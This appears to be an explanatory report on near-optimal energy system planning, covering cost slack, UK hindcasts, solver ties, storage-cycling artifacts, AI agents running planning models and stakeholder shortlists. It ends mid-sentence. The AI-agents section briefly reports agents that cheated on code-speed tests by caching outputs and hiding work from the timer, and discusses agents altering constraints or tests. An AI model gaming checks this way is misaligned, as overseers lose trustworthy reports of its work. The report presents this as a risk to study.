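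One common assumption, that all investments are fixed in advance, should instead make the near-optimal space look smaller. The factory model of Schricker and colleagues makes this assumption for investments up to 2045, while real planners could revise the later ones as prices become known. Schricker and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out this ability may make their results too cautious.

Models can also distort results near the end of the period they cover because, as Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain, they do not properly account for how long investments last. This often favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build but expensive to run, over wind, solar and hydropower. Correcting the distortion changes the relative costs of technologies, so it could widen the near-optimal range for one technology and narrow it for another.

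### Plants that come in whole units

Requiring whole plants rules out designs that use a fraction of a plant, so fewer designs fit within a fixed budget. The size of this effect depends on the size of the plants. If each plant produces 20 TWh a year, the region can have zero, one or two solar plants at 1% slack. If a single plant had to supply all 100 TWh, the region could afford only the wind plant at 1% slack. At 2%, it could choose either wind or solar, but not a mixture.

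On a continental scale, most plants are small compared with the slack. At Neumann and Brown's prices, a 5-megawatt wind turbine costs about 0.6 million euros a year, while a slack of 0.5% of the system cost is 1.2 billion. Neumann and Brown also let transmission line capacity vary continuously. They argue that this is as accurate as choosing whole lines, because solvers for whole-number problems normally stop close to the optimum instead of finding it exactly.

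Equipment comes in whole units, and this matters more at a single site. Schricker, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Gotta catch ‘em all*, modelled a factory that could add capacity only in fixed steps. They first mapped the near-optimal space as if capacity could take any value, using 2,144 searches to cover at least 95% of its volume. They then found 128 designs made of whole steps within 1% of the lowest cost.

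All 128 designs included wind turbines and heat storage, and none included an organic Rankine cycle, a machine that generates electricity from waste heat. Requiring whole units therefore made the machine a must-avoid at 1% slack, although many choices remained for other equipment. The method works because only the capacities come in steps, while costs still rise in proportion to capacity. Any whole-unit design inside the continuous near-optimal space is therefore also near-optimal.

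### Economies of scale and learning

Economies of scale can make a mixture of two plans cost much more than either plan alone. Suppose a region must spend 200 million euros a year on ports, workshops and training if it builds any wind power, and the same amount again if it builds any solar. Beyond these fixed costs, wind power costs 48 euros per megawatt-hour and solar costs 49.

| Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Original cost (billion euros) | Cost with start-up charges (billion euros) |
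|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.000 | 5.000 |
| 75 | 25 | 5.025 | 5.225 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.050 | 5.250 |
| 25 | 75 | 5.075 | 5.275 |
| 0 | 100 | 5.100 | 5.100 |

The two pure plans cost the same as before, but any mixture requires paying both start-up charges. At 2% slack, only the two pure plans are near-optimal. Searches that minimize and maximize solar would still return 0 and 100 TWh, and an analyst who assumed convexity would wrongly conclude that every mixture in between was near-optimal too.

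Kchaou and colleagues mixed known designs to get many alternatives for hydrogen imports within seconds. This shortcut also fails when there are economies of scale, so an analyst has to check the cost of each mixture.

*Exploring the Near-Optimal Solution Space* (Voll, Hennen and colleagues, 2013) shows that near-optimal designs can still be plentiful under these conditions. It modelled a German pharmaceutical site with whole machines, economies of scale and efficiencies that changed with the load. The economies of scale were large, with the smallest boiler listed at 340 euros per kilowatt and the largest at 27.

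The ten best combinations of equipment were within 0.17% of one another in net present value, which here combines the cost of new equipment with ten years of energy and maintenance. All ten kept an existing boiler and an existing chiller and used two engines that produce both heat and electricity. They differed mainly in their chillers. Some had three on the main site and others had five, and one had no heat-driven chillers on the second site.

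The plans look this close partly because the difference is measured against total cost, most of which was for energy that the site had to buy in some form under any plan. The best plan cost 47 million euros in total, so 0.17% was about 80,000 euros, or 3.4% of the 2.35 million euros spent on new equipment.

Some choices also affected cost much more than others. Keeping the old equipment would have cost 76 million euros, over 60% more than the best plan, and would not have supplied the cooling that a new production process needed. Modernizing the site was therefore clearly worthwhile, but the exact set of chillers made little difference to the cost.

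In *The optimum is not enough*, Voll, Jennings and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion for three real projects, one each at industrial, district and urban scale. They found that many different combinations of equipment had similar values in all three, and considered it unproductive to rank the designs by a single number. Neumann and Brown also list a 2017 study by Maike Hennen and colleagues that generated 384 designs within 10% of the lowest cost for an urban energy system.

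Technological learning, the fall in a technology's price as manufacturers gain experience, can separate designs in the same way as economies of scale. A common formula is

price = a × (cumulative production)^−b,

where a and b are constants. If each doubling of production cuts the price by 20%, b is about 0.32. Suppose wind power would cost 50 euros per megawatt-hour if the region built only wind, and that manufacturers learned only from this region's orders. Building half as much would then leave the price at 62.50 euros. Splitting the orders between wind and solar would slow the learning for both, so specializing in either one could be cheaper than a mixture.

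But most regions buy from a world market. If the region accounted for 1% of the world's cumulative wind production, halving its share would raise the price by only 0.16%, to 50.08 euros. Learning is therefore a stronger objection to flatness in models of the whole world than in models of one country or factory. Neumann and Brown's European study does not test the effect of learning, because it fixes each technology's price regardless of how much the system builds.

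### Close substitutes

The main argument for flat optima being real is that some technologies do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. For example, the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) points out that onshore and offshore wind turbines both supply electricity in winter, when Europe's demand peaks.

This would explain why one kind of turbine could cheaply replace the other in Neumann and Brown's system, but at least one kind was needed. If simplification had made all technologies interchangeable, wind power as a whole should have been easier to eliminate.

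This argument relies on the assumed prices. If solar cost 56 euros per megawatt-hour instead of 51, the penalty in the original example would be 6 million euros per TWh, and a 1% slack would allow only about 8 TWh. But Neumann and Brown's later study varied five technology costs and still found wide ranges, which shows that flatness does not depend on one particular set of prices.

A planner can check individual designs without mapping the whole space again, by fixing their capacities from the simple model in a more detailed one and calculating the cost of running the system. If the simple model only left out constraints, the detailed model's minimum cost cannot be lower than the simple model's. Any design that works in the detailed model and stays within the original budget in euros is therefore near-optimal there too.

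## Have real energy transitions followed the least-cost path?

The United Kingdom's electricity system did not follow the least-cost path between 1990 and 2014. It cost 12% to 16% more than the cheapest path a planning model could find in hindsight. This estimate comes from *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016), which uses a hindcast, meaning it runs a model over past years and compares the results with what happened. The paper describes itself as the first study of its kind.

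### Twenty-five years of British electricity

Trutnevyte modelled power stations, imports and pumped storage in five-year steps, with three levels of demand and no transmission grid. As far as records allowed, she used actual historical fuel prices, construction costs and electricity demand. Historical data on operating and maintenance costs were scarce, so she took these from modelling studies of the 2000s.

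Trutnevyte then calculated what the real system had cost, using the same prices and leaving out the same things. The deviation is the percentage by which this cost exceeded the minimum. Both costs are totals since 1990, discounted so that later spending counts for less. To see whether errors in the data could explain the deviation, she repeated the calculation 500 times at each of two discount rates, randomly varying costs, demand and some plant characteristics.

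| Discount rate | Deviation by 2004 | Deviation by 2014 | Range by 2014 across 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Most of the extra cost came late in the period. If the cheapest path had cost the same every year, these figures would mean the actual system cost about 40% more than the cheapest one from 2005 to 2014, at either discount rate. The total is lower at 8% because the higher rate gives those years less weight.

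Some deviation from the least-cost path by 2014 was almost inevitable, because Britain could have avoided it only by building one of the cheapest possible systems. The size of the deviation is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurred.

### Why the paths parted

In the early 1990s, British companies rapidly built efficient gas power stations, a period known as the "dash for gas". The cheapest path had fewer of these gas stations and more new coal and nuclear plants. Trutnevyte attributes most of the deviation to this difference.

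One reason is that the model had perfect foresight. Its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000, the year Britain's gas production peaked. Investors in the early 1990s could not have foreseen that rise.

Market liberalization also favoured gas. The government had privatized the electricity industry and wanted new companies to compete with the dominant generators. Regional electricity companies bought power from gas plants that they partly owned, and the regulator let them pass the cost on to customers. The regulator allowed this despite evidence that the new plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced, so it was willing to accept some extra cost for the sake of competition.

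Coal and nuclear power faced obstacles that the model left out. The government approved the Sizewell B nuclear plant in 1986, but the plant did not open until 1994 because of uncertain public support and the nuclear industry's debts. Estimates at the time also had nuclear power costing more than gas. Pollution rules discouraged new coal plants, and more than half of the country's deep coal mines had closed by 1992. The model did not count the cost of air pollution or long-term storage of nuclear waste, which made both technologies look cheaper.

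The actual and cheapest paths separated further after 2005, when climate policy, which the model did not include, brought more renewable power. The model also had the fall in demand after the 2008 economic crisis as an input, so capacity shrank on the cheapest path while companies kept building.

### How much of the extra cost was a choice?

The deviation combines costs that Britain accepted for other benefits with costs that nobody foresaw. Suppose the region from the earlier examples expects gas power to cost 49 euros per megawatt-hour and wind power 50, so it builds only gas plants. If gas power ends up costing 58 euros, a hindcast will show that the region spent 16% more than necessary, even though its planners tried only to minimize cost.

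Each of the 500 random runs changed the inputs but still gave the model all of them in advance. The runs support Trutnevyte's conclusion that errors in the data cannot explain the whole deviation, but they do not measure the effect of foresight. She suggests repeating the exercise with limited foresight and with the costs that people expected at the time.

Modelling limited foresight would probably make the deviation smaller, because it could raise the cost of the modelled path but not lower it. Adding a missing policy that the actual system complied with would also shrink the deviation or leave it unchanged. Trutnevyte argues that a limit on greenhouse gases after 2008 would have made little difference, since the cheapest path added no capacity then. Still, 16% probably overstates the extra cost that Britain knowingly accepted.

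### Why containing history is a weak test

Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal scenarios at each discount rate. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts (GW) across them. The most different scenarios included one dominated by coal, one with a second dash for gas and several with wind power. Unlike the cheapest scenarios alone, the near-optimal scenarios together covered a range of costs and emissions that included those of the real system.

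This result follows largely from how Trutnevyte set the slack. She used the largest deviation she had found, 23% at the lower discount rate and 17% at the higher one, so the real system was within the budget in every run. Whatever Britain had built would have been in the near-optimal space, as long as it also satisfied the model's constraints.

A harder test would be to fix the slack before looking at the outcome. At 10% slack, the main runs at both discount rates would have excluded the path Britain took. At 5%, all 1,000 random runs would have excluded it.

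A near-optimal space that contains the real system also contains a great many others. Trutnevyte writes that a sampled scenario would match history only "by sheer luck". She recommends using the space to find limits, such as the least and most gas power a country might build, rather than to predict a particular outcome.

### What past scenarios missed

Trutnevyte's test used the demand that actually occurred, but planners have to guess demand in advance. If they guess wrong, the real system can fall outside the near-optimal space however much slack is allowed. For example, if the region plans for 100 TWh a year but needs only 80, a system that generates 80 TWh is outside the space, however cheap it is, because it doesn't meet the planned demand.

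*The promise and the proof* (Gharde, 2025) describes a comparison of more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2002 to 2009 with what later happened. Energy demand fell to a level that was plausible in only one of the scenarios. Most scenarios assumed that coal plants with carbon capture would operate at scale by 2022, but the UK closed its last coal plant without building any such system at scale. Many also included widespread use of hydrogen in transport and heating, where oil and gas still dominate.

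Gharde partly blames cost optimization, because most of the scenarios used it. The only set that included such low demand came from the Tyndall Centre, where Gharde works, and used backcasting, which works backwards from a desired future. But the comparison does not show that optimization caused the error. Many least-cost models take demand as an input, so a modeller could have entered a lower figure. Searching for near-optimal designs would not have corrected the error either, since they would all have had to meet the same demand.

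An older set of scenarios had a related problem. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed 12 UK scenario exercises published between 1978 and 2002. They judged each set of scenarios by whether it covered a wide enough range and varied the factors that turned out to matter, not by how accurately it predicted the future.

They found that modellers mostly chose scenarios that reflected the debates of their time. After the first oil crisis, a 1978 government paper gave a single forecast, with 2% economic growth and rising energy prices, and claimed that it covered "a wide range of possible futures". Researchers who thought demand would be lower responded with scenarios built around energy conservation. A 1982 study compared futures with and without nuclear power, possibly because of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1994, one exercise combined three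 sets of discount rates with six sets of assumptions about fuel prices, environmental concern and nuclear power to produce 18 scenarios.

Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend paying more attention to structural changes, such as shifts in how a country governs its energy system. Privatization, one such shift, helped bring about the dash for gas. Adding scenarios with different fuel prices would not have revealed it.

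### Hindcasts of other countries

An American hindcast gave a more favourable result. *Historical Comparison of Capacity Build Decisions from the Regional Energy Deployment System*, a study by NREL (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), compared the ReEDS model's simulated capacity additions in the United States from 2010 to 2016 with what companies built. After three adjustments, the model reproduced the national totals reasonably well. This was an easier test than the British one because it covered only seven years and companies had probably planned many of the new plants before 2010. The modellers also knew the outcome when they made the adjustments.

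Trutnevyte's group has since extended its work to 31 countries (the 27 EU members plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland). Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte (2022), in *Historic data of the national electricity system transitions in Europe in 1990–2019*, assembled the inputs from 528 sources, but they still had to assume plant lifetimes, discount rates and the maximum speed of construction. Where a country's investment costs were missing, they often used the average for the other countries. These hindcasts therefore still have some parametric uncertainty.

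The next problem was how to measure accuracy. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022), in *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, compared 24 measures and recommend using five together. One of the five is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or SMAPE. If m is the modelled value for a year and a is the actual value, a common form is

SMAPE = the average over all years of |m − a| ÷ ((m + a)/2).

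If a model has 30 GW of wind power in a year when the country had 10 GW, the error for that year is the difference between the two figures (20 GW) divided by their average (also 20 GW), or 100%. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out. If the model leaves out a technology, the error is 200% whether the country had 1 GW of it or 50 GW.

Fisch-Romito, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-country evidence on societal factors to include in energy transition modelling*, used SMAPE to test whether social factors make a model more realistic. Their model does not search for the cheapest path over the whole period. It moves forward one year at a time, estimates demand five years ahead and divides new investment among technologies according to their costs. They added six factors, alone and in combination, which gave up to 64 versions for each country:

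- owners keep old plants running if they are still profitable
- owners close plants early if a replacement is cheaper
- investors give less weight to cost
- financing costs differ by country and technology
- public opposition can block a technology, and strong support makes wind and solar cheaper
- market rules and state ownership affect the cost of investing in renewables.

In 29 of the 31 countries, the most accurate version of the model for installed capacity included at least one of these factors. It improved on the basic model by less than 5% in 13 countries, by 5% to 15% in ten, and by more than 15% in six, including the United Kingdom. In those six, the added factors mainly helped the model capture the growth of renewables after 2010. The most accurate version included public acceptance in 18 countries, financing costs in 15, and the continued use of old plants in 14.

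These results suggest that social factors explain part of the gap between models and history. They may exaggerate the benefit of including them, though, because the best of 64 versions can beat the basic model partly by luck when all are scored on the same data. Many combinations of factors made the model less accurate. In 11 countries, the best version for capacity was worse than the basic model on carbon dioxide emissions, the renewable share of electricity or both. The score also adds up the errors for all technologies, so a large percentage error in a minor technology can count as much as one in a major technology.

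Past errors could also show how uncertain new projections are. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries*, ran a least-cost model as if they were making projections in each year from 1990 to 2009. They converted its errors up to 2010 into probability ranges and checked these against 2011–2019. Their preliminary results suggest that different outputs need different methods. There is also little data on the long-range projections where planners need it most, with only one error for a projection 20 years ahead compared with 20 for projections one year ahead.

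### Choosing a slack from history

British history is one of the few pieces of evidence behind the 2% to 20% slack that modellers usually allow. It shows that a real system can end up well over 5% above the minimum cost, so modellers should not treat 5% as the limit of what might happen. But some of the extra cost was unplanned, so this history does not show that people will agree to pay 9% to 23% more. Surveys of what people say they would pay are separate evidence.

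The British percentages also measure something different from the slack in many other studies. Trutnevyte added up costs over 25 years, starting with the power stations that existed in 1990, whereas Neumann and Brown applied their slack to the yearly cost of a future European system that their model builds mostly from scratch. The British deviation also depended heavily on the period, rising from 5% after 15 years to 12–16% after 25.

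The evidence on cost also comes from one country during an unusual period. Trutnevyte warns against applying the result directly to countries with different market systems, and suggests that deviations could be larger during a rapid move away from fossil fuels. The 31-country study by Fisch-Romito and colleagues does not show whether the cost result holds more widely, because it measures errors in capacity, emissions and renewable generation instead of extra cost.

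The right slack also depends on what the modeller wants to learn. A planner looking for good, affordable plans can choose 5% if that is what the budget allows, and has no reason to widen it to account for past mistakes. A forecaster needs a wider range of costs and also has to vary demand and policy. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* allowed a slack of up to 125% in its Arctic project to show participants vastly different systems.

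## What decides between nearly equal plans when a model is optimized hard?

Small details determine which plan the model selects, such as a slight difference in an assumed cost, the way the solver works, or something the model wrongly treats as free. When the cost of solar power fell from 51 to 49 euros per megawatt-hour in the original wind-and-solar region, the cheapest plan switched from all wind to all solar, but the minimum cost fell by only 2%. A small change in an assumed cost can therefore replace the whole plan while barely changing the estimated minimum cost.

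A short calculation shows how far cost errors can move the optimum. Let c be the assumed unit costs and c′ the true ones, none of them negative, and suppose each true cost is within a fraction δ of the assumed one. Let x* be the cheapest plan at the assumed costs and x′ the cheapest at the true costs. Then

(1 − δ) c·x′ ≤ c′·x′ ≤ c′·x* ≤ (1 + δ) c·x*.

If the cost assumptions are off by at most a fraction δ, the truly cheapest plan therefore costs at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum at the assumed costs. That puts it within 4.1% of the minimum for errors of up to 2% and within 22% for errors of up to 10%, but where it falls in that range can't be determined from the model's single optimum.

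Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne raised this problem in 1984, when they criticized *Energy in a Finite World*, a global study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) that had made urgent policy recommendations. In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin argued that several of the main results were effectively fixed in the input data and passed through the models unchanged. He also disputed the study's claim that its results were robust. In a 1983 working paper, he had tested how they changed with different estimates of cheap uranium and different relative costs. IIASA researchers replied that he had examined only the quantitative part of a broader study.

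The institute's own modellers later acknowledged a similar weakness in *A Stochastic Version of the Dynamic Linear Programming Model MESSAGE III* (1995), which warns that results from repeated runs with different inputs will probably not be robust to small changes in parameters.

### Exact ties

If wind and solar both cost 50 euros, every mix of the two costs 5 billion euros. The simplex algorithm always ends at a corner, so it returns either all wind or all solar. The result can depend on its starting point or on the order in which the modeller listed the variables.

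An interior-point solver moves through the inside of the feasible region instead. When plans tie exactly, it typically ends near the middle of them, which here is half wind and half solar. Many solvers then run a step called crossover, which moves the answer to a corner, but modellers sometimes skip it to save time.

Choosing a plan from the middle as a compromise is also arbitrary because, as with even sampling, the result depends on how technologies are listed. For example, listing rooftop solar and solar farms separately raises solar's total share in the middle plan from half to two-thirds.

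In the example by Viens and colleagues with two equally cheap generators, the commercial solver Gurobi assigned all the output to the first. A reader who saw only that result might think the second was uneconomic.

### Arbitrary and biased choices

These choices are arbitrary because nothing in the model favours one tied plan over another. A choice is biased if the model omits a cost or contains an error that consistently makes one kind of plan look cheaper. Storage provides documented cases of both.

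When a renewable power system has more electricity than it can use, its operator would normally turn some turbines down. A model can instead waste the surplus by charging and discharging the same store at once, because each cycle loses energy. A single lithium-ion battery can't do this. *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) reports that modellers had seen this behaviour in 12 of 18 well-established energy models.

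The choice is arbitrary when wind, solar and storage cost nothing to run, because wasting energy by charging and discharging storage at the same time then costs the same as turning turbines down. In a fully renewable model of Germany, Parzen and colleagues found this happening in about 5,200 hours of the year, averaged over the model's locations. It made storage use appear up to 23% higher but hardly affected total cost or the amount of capacity built.

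Kittel and Schill (2021), in *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling*, describe how a renewable energy target can bias a model towards wasting energy in storage. Suppose a model requires renewable generation to equal at least 80% of demand over the year, but doesn't count storage losses as part of that demand. In a windy hour, demand is 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and turbines generate 102. The model puts 10 MWh into storage and takes 8 out in the same hour. The other 2 MWh are lost but still count towards the target, so cycling storage this way can be cheaper than building more turbines.

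In their model, loosely based on Germany, this led to less wind capacity and more coal power. Carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher than under a rule that made renewables cover all storage losses. When the rule made renewables cover only 80% of the losses, emissions were 6% higher. Part of the increase was because the looser rules also required less renewable generation.

Biases can also come from costs that the model leaves out. If wind power costs 49.90 euros at the windiest site and 50 euros elsewhere, a model with no cost for crowding will fill the windiest site first, even though this saves only 0.2%. Lombardi and colleagues report that cost-optimal designs tend to crowd wind farms onto a few of the windiest sites, and that they include transmission lines that would hardly be used. Such a line may be worthwhile in the model because it helps in a few difficult hours, but the people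 who have to approve or pay for it may disagree.

### How often is the model's favourite truly cheaper?

Suppose the modelled costs of two plans differ by 1%. Each plan also has costs that the model leaves out, such as delays caused by local opposition. These have the same average for both plans, but vary independently with a standard deviation of 5% of the system cost. The difference between the two plans' unmodelled costs then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1%. If the costs follow a normal distribution and d is the modelled difference in percent, the probability that the model's favourite is truly cheaper is

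P = Φ(d ÷ 7.1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Modelled difference | Chance that the model's favourite is truly cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 92% |

When two plans differ by 1% in modelled cost, the model is only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying the cheaper one. If ten other plans each cost 1% more than the model's cheapest plan, that plan has about a 12% chance of actually being the cheapest of the 11, compared with 9% for a plan picked at random. It is still the best single guess if the planner knows only the modelled costs.

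The result depends on how correlated the two plans' unmodelled costs are. If the correlation is 0.9, for example because both plans face the same delays, most of the uncertainty cancels out and the plan the model ranks as cheaper is actually cheaper 67% of the time.

Bias can make the plan a model ranks first less than 50% likely to be the cheaper one. Suppose that plan looks cheap because it puts every turbine on one crowded site, which makes its unmodelled costs 3% higher on average. If the two plans' costs are independent, it is actually cheaper only 39% of the time.

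### What a stronger planner changes

A stronger planner cannot improve on the optimum of a fixed linear program, because an ordinary solver already finds it. It can make a difference when it searches more designs in a simulator too complicated for any solver to optimize exactly, or when it writes and changes the model itself.

Searching more plans also turns up larger errors. Suppose every plan has the same true cost, but the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the lowest estimate will be 1.5% below the true cost among 10 plans, 2.5% below among 100 and 3.9% below among 10,000. Because of this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, the larger search appears to save more money even though every plan costs the same.

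In practice, similar plans share many of the same errors, so 10,000 plans provide far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to be wrong. Some plans really are cheaper, and a larger search is more likely to find them. Extra search is therefore most useful when the true differences between plans are large compared with the errors, which is often not the case near a flat optimum.

### AI agents that run planning models

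Researchers have begun giving planning work to AI agents, language models that run software, read the results and decide what to try next. In the largest test here, *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each as a single agent and as a team, to plan electricity systems in New York, the central United States, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil.

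The agents chose which technologies the model could build, set limits on them and decided how many hours batteries should last. The planning software PyPSA then found the cheapest investments and hourly operation within those choices. A second program checked voltages and currents on typical local distribution lines. The agents could not change the carbon limit or the tests that a plan had to pass.

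All 40 searches produced a plan that passed. For each system and year, the costs of the four set-ups were within 0.3% of one another, and in Brazil they were identical to the nearest thousand dollars. This is weak evidence of the agents' own skill, because every search started from a default design that let PyPSA build anything available, which left much of the design to the solver. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with a fixed sequence of checks to measure what their decisions add.

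The close agreement also doesn't show that the plans are right, because all four set-ups used the same cost model. For Brazil in 2035, all four produced plans with 120 gigawatts (GW) of wind and no batteries, while the official plan has 50 GW of wind and 6.6 GW of batteries. For South Africa, their plans had about 6 GW of wind, while the official plan has 26 GW. The official plans use different assumptions, so these gaps don't show which plans are better.

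An earlier set of 96 searches used a much looser carbon limit. In 36 cases, the second program's checks on local lines ruled out a design that was cheaper than one that had already passed. In one search for Texas, removing a planned line upgrade saved 0.22% and would have looked like an improvement without the voltage check, but it left voltage too low for three hours of the year. The agents restored the upgrade in the next round.

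Agents can also search efficiently when an exact solver is hard to use. In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) had three Claude models design a building's energy system by trial and error in a simulator. Each run had 50 simulations, while standard search methods had 300. The agents' best design cost 3.53 million euros over 25 years, 0.23% less than the best from an evolutionary search and 1.20% less than the best from a Bayesian one. The agents typically came within 1% of that cost after 18 to 28 simulations, compared with 192 for the evolutionary search. Their best design was only about 8,000 euros cheaper than the evolutionary search's, so the time saved may matter more.

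Other tests found basic mistakes, mostly with older models. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) tested agents on six levels of grid-connection problems, and the agents solved only the two easiest, on grids with 100 and 1,000 nodes. The GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in every attempt at these levels, but the DeepSeek V4 Pro agent failed half its attempts at the easiest one because it left out part of the new load. It noticed the mistake, but a software fault kept returning the old results. When the agents then picked the lowest-cost solution, their choices did not match the solver's numbers. The failures on larger grids came from limitations in the surrounding software, some of which the developers have since fixed.

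In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) cite a 47.5% pass rate on three power-system tasks in another benchmark. They built a broader set of 243 tasks, 50 of which involve quantitative modelling, such as estimating a battery's revenue.

Agents that write the optimization model can introduce less obvious errors. *SemOPT* (2026) defines a semantic error as one where the program runs and returns a result but doesn't represent the intended problem. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a test of language models on large optimization problems, typical errors included leaving out capacity limits or the rule that flows must balance. Missing or wrong constraints made up 39% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.6. For the newer Claude Fable 5, programming mistakes were the largest category. These are shares of each model's errors, so they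 don't show how often each model failed.

Leaving out a constraint never raises the modelled cost. In the earlier example where the grid could carry only 80 TWh of wind power, a program that omitted the limit would return the all-wind plan at 5 billion euros instead of a valid plan at 5.02 billion. If a planner asks an agent for ten versions of the model and keeps the one with the lowest cost, the planner will tend to select a version with a missing constraint, even if the agent omitted it by accident.

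The idea that AI agents would exploit model flaws more than solvers do is an inference from what each can change. A solver can change only the decisions in the model, while an agent with access to the code might also change the constraints, the inputs or the tests. There is some evidence for this from another field. Buonanno and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents trying to speed up code for graphics processors often cheated, for example by storing old outputs or hiding work from the program that measured speed.

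An agent could also notice a flaw and report it, which a solver can't do. A direct test would be to give both the same flawed planning model and compare how often their plans rely on the flaw.

### Can better models solve the problem?

Modellers can remove many artifacts once they know about them, but the fix depends on whether the choice was arbitrary or biased. A small running cost is enough to settle an arbitrary tie. In Parzen and colleagues' model, adding 1 euro per megawatt-hour removed most of the wasteful storage use without changing what the model built, and 10 euros removed all of it. With a less accurate solver setting, it took 100 euros, enough to distort the results.

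Adding a cost corrects a biased choice only if the cost outweighs the false saving. Kittel and Schill therefore advise against raising storage costs in models with a renewable target, and recommend correcting the target so that renewables must cover all storage losses. This correction eliminated the problem in their model but made the target slightly too strict, so a system required to reach 80% renewable electricity reached 81.2%.

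A less reliable fix is to add yes-or-no variables that stop each store from charging and discharging at once. The model can still waste energy by charging a store in one region while discharging one in another. These variables also make the model harder to solve and its near-optimal space non-convex. Neumann and Brown allowed simultaneous charging and discharging in their European model to keep it convex.

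Fixing one flaw also leaves the others in place. After each correction, the solver returns the cheapest remaining plan, which near a flat optimum may cost only slightly more and depend on a different omission. Simultaneous charging and discharging is easy to spot in a model's output, but nothing there shows that residents will block a wind farm. Lee and colleagues caught the missing line upgrade because they had thought to test voltage.

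## How do people choose among hundreds of near-optimal plans?

People usually choose from a shortlist that someone else has prepared, because hundreds of complete energy systems are too many to compare. Bergup and colleagues report that people who received a large set of plans in a project at Ruhr University Bochum found it difficult to interpret. But whoever draws up a shortlist also decides which differences matter. For example, a modeller who presents the plans with the most wind power and the most solar assumes that people disagree about technologies, while residents may care more about which valley gets the turbines.

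There is some early evidence that a varied shortlist helps people choose. Hopkins, Brill and Wong had called for human trials of this kind in 1981. In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) presented experimental evidence that people working with a model decide better when they see a few different plans than when they see several similar ones, such as a sensitivity analysis might produce. This evidence compares two kinds of shortlist, so it doesn't show whether people would do better still with hundreds of plans. According to Lombardi and colleagues, the early experiments also used simple problems.

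### Ways to narrow the set

Filters and sliders show only the plans that meet a user's limits, as in the online explorer for the 441 European designs. A decision tree does the same through a series of questions. Both show only plans that the search has already found, so an empty result doesn't mean that no suitable plan exists.

A computer can also pick the few plans that differ most from one another. In the region with wind, solar and gas, the three most different plans at 2% slack are one with only wind, one with only solar, and one with half wind and half gas. None of them uses all three technologies, although many near-optimal plans do. This method therefore tends to leave out compromises. The selection also depends on how the modeller measures difference. For example, two plans with the same turbines in different places are identical if the modeller compares only national totals.

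Clustering groups similar plans and shows one typical plan, or archetype, for each group. This hides the differences within each group, one of which might have settled a local dispute. An archetype that is an average may also be impossible to build if the model includes yes-or-no decisions.

Another option is to remove dominated plans, which are worse than some other plan on every variable considered. *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) tested search methods on a simplified energy model and found that older methods produced fewer non-dominated plans than one designed to look for them. But someone has to decide which variables count and whether more or less of each is better. Plan C in the earlier sewage example was dominated on cost and pollution, but it kept treatment plants away from 800 homes.

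Bergup and colleagues use a more cautious rule, excluding a plan only if a cheaper one would be just as different by the measure used in that search. Some of their plans still contained surplus equipment.

### Mixing plans during a meeting

Interpolation lets people create new plans by mixing existing ones. Lau and colleagues tested it on a three-zone model of New England, using 200 plans within 10% of the lowest cost. A laptop produced 50 mixtures in 0.03 seconds, while each run of the full model took about ten minutes. When they added a cap on gas capacity, 200 new searches among the mixtures took about two seconds.

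This is fast enough for live negotiations. Lau and colleagues imagine an environmental group that looks for the plan using the least prime farmland and a climate group that limits new gas plants. The groups could then combine their demands and see which plans remained within the budget.

The mixtures are less accurate than the full model. Lau and colleagues ran the 50 mixed plans through it and found that mixing had overstated total cost by about 3% on average and by up to 7%. That average error is as large as the whole slack in some studies. Emissions estimates were usually within 10%. Estimates for individual zones were less reliable, which is a problem if each negotiator cares most about one zone.

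Lau and colleagues also use mixing to explore smaller budgets without new model runs. To get plans within 6% of the lowest cost, they combine 60% of each 10% plan with 40% of the cheapest plan. The mixed plans fit the smaller budget, but mixing shrinks every capacity range by 40%. The true ranges usually shrink less, because the first few percent of slack provide most of the choice. A budget slider that worked this way would make tight budgets look more restrictive than they are.

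### Using people's choices to guide a new search

Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use people's favourite plans to direct a second search. They tested the method on a carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal, with 10% slack and 18 regions where the model could build wind and solar power. The method has four steps:

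1. Run an ordinary search, which produced 260 plans for Portugal.
2. Let people explore the plans and choose their favourites, without having to give reasons. The five most popular plans go forward.
3. Compare each favourite with the average plan. If it has at least 15% more of a technology than average, treat that technology as wanted. If it has at least 15% less, treat the technology as unwanted.
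4. Search again for plans with more of what people seem to want and less of what they don't.

The objective in the last step is to

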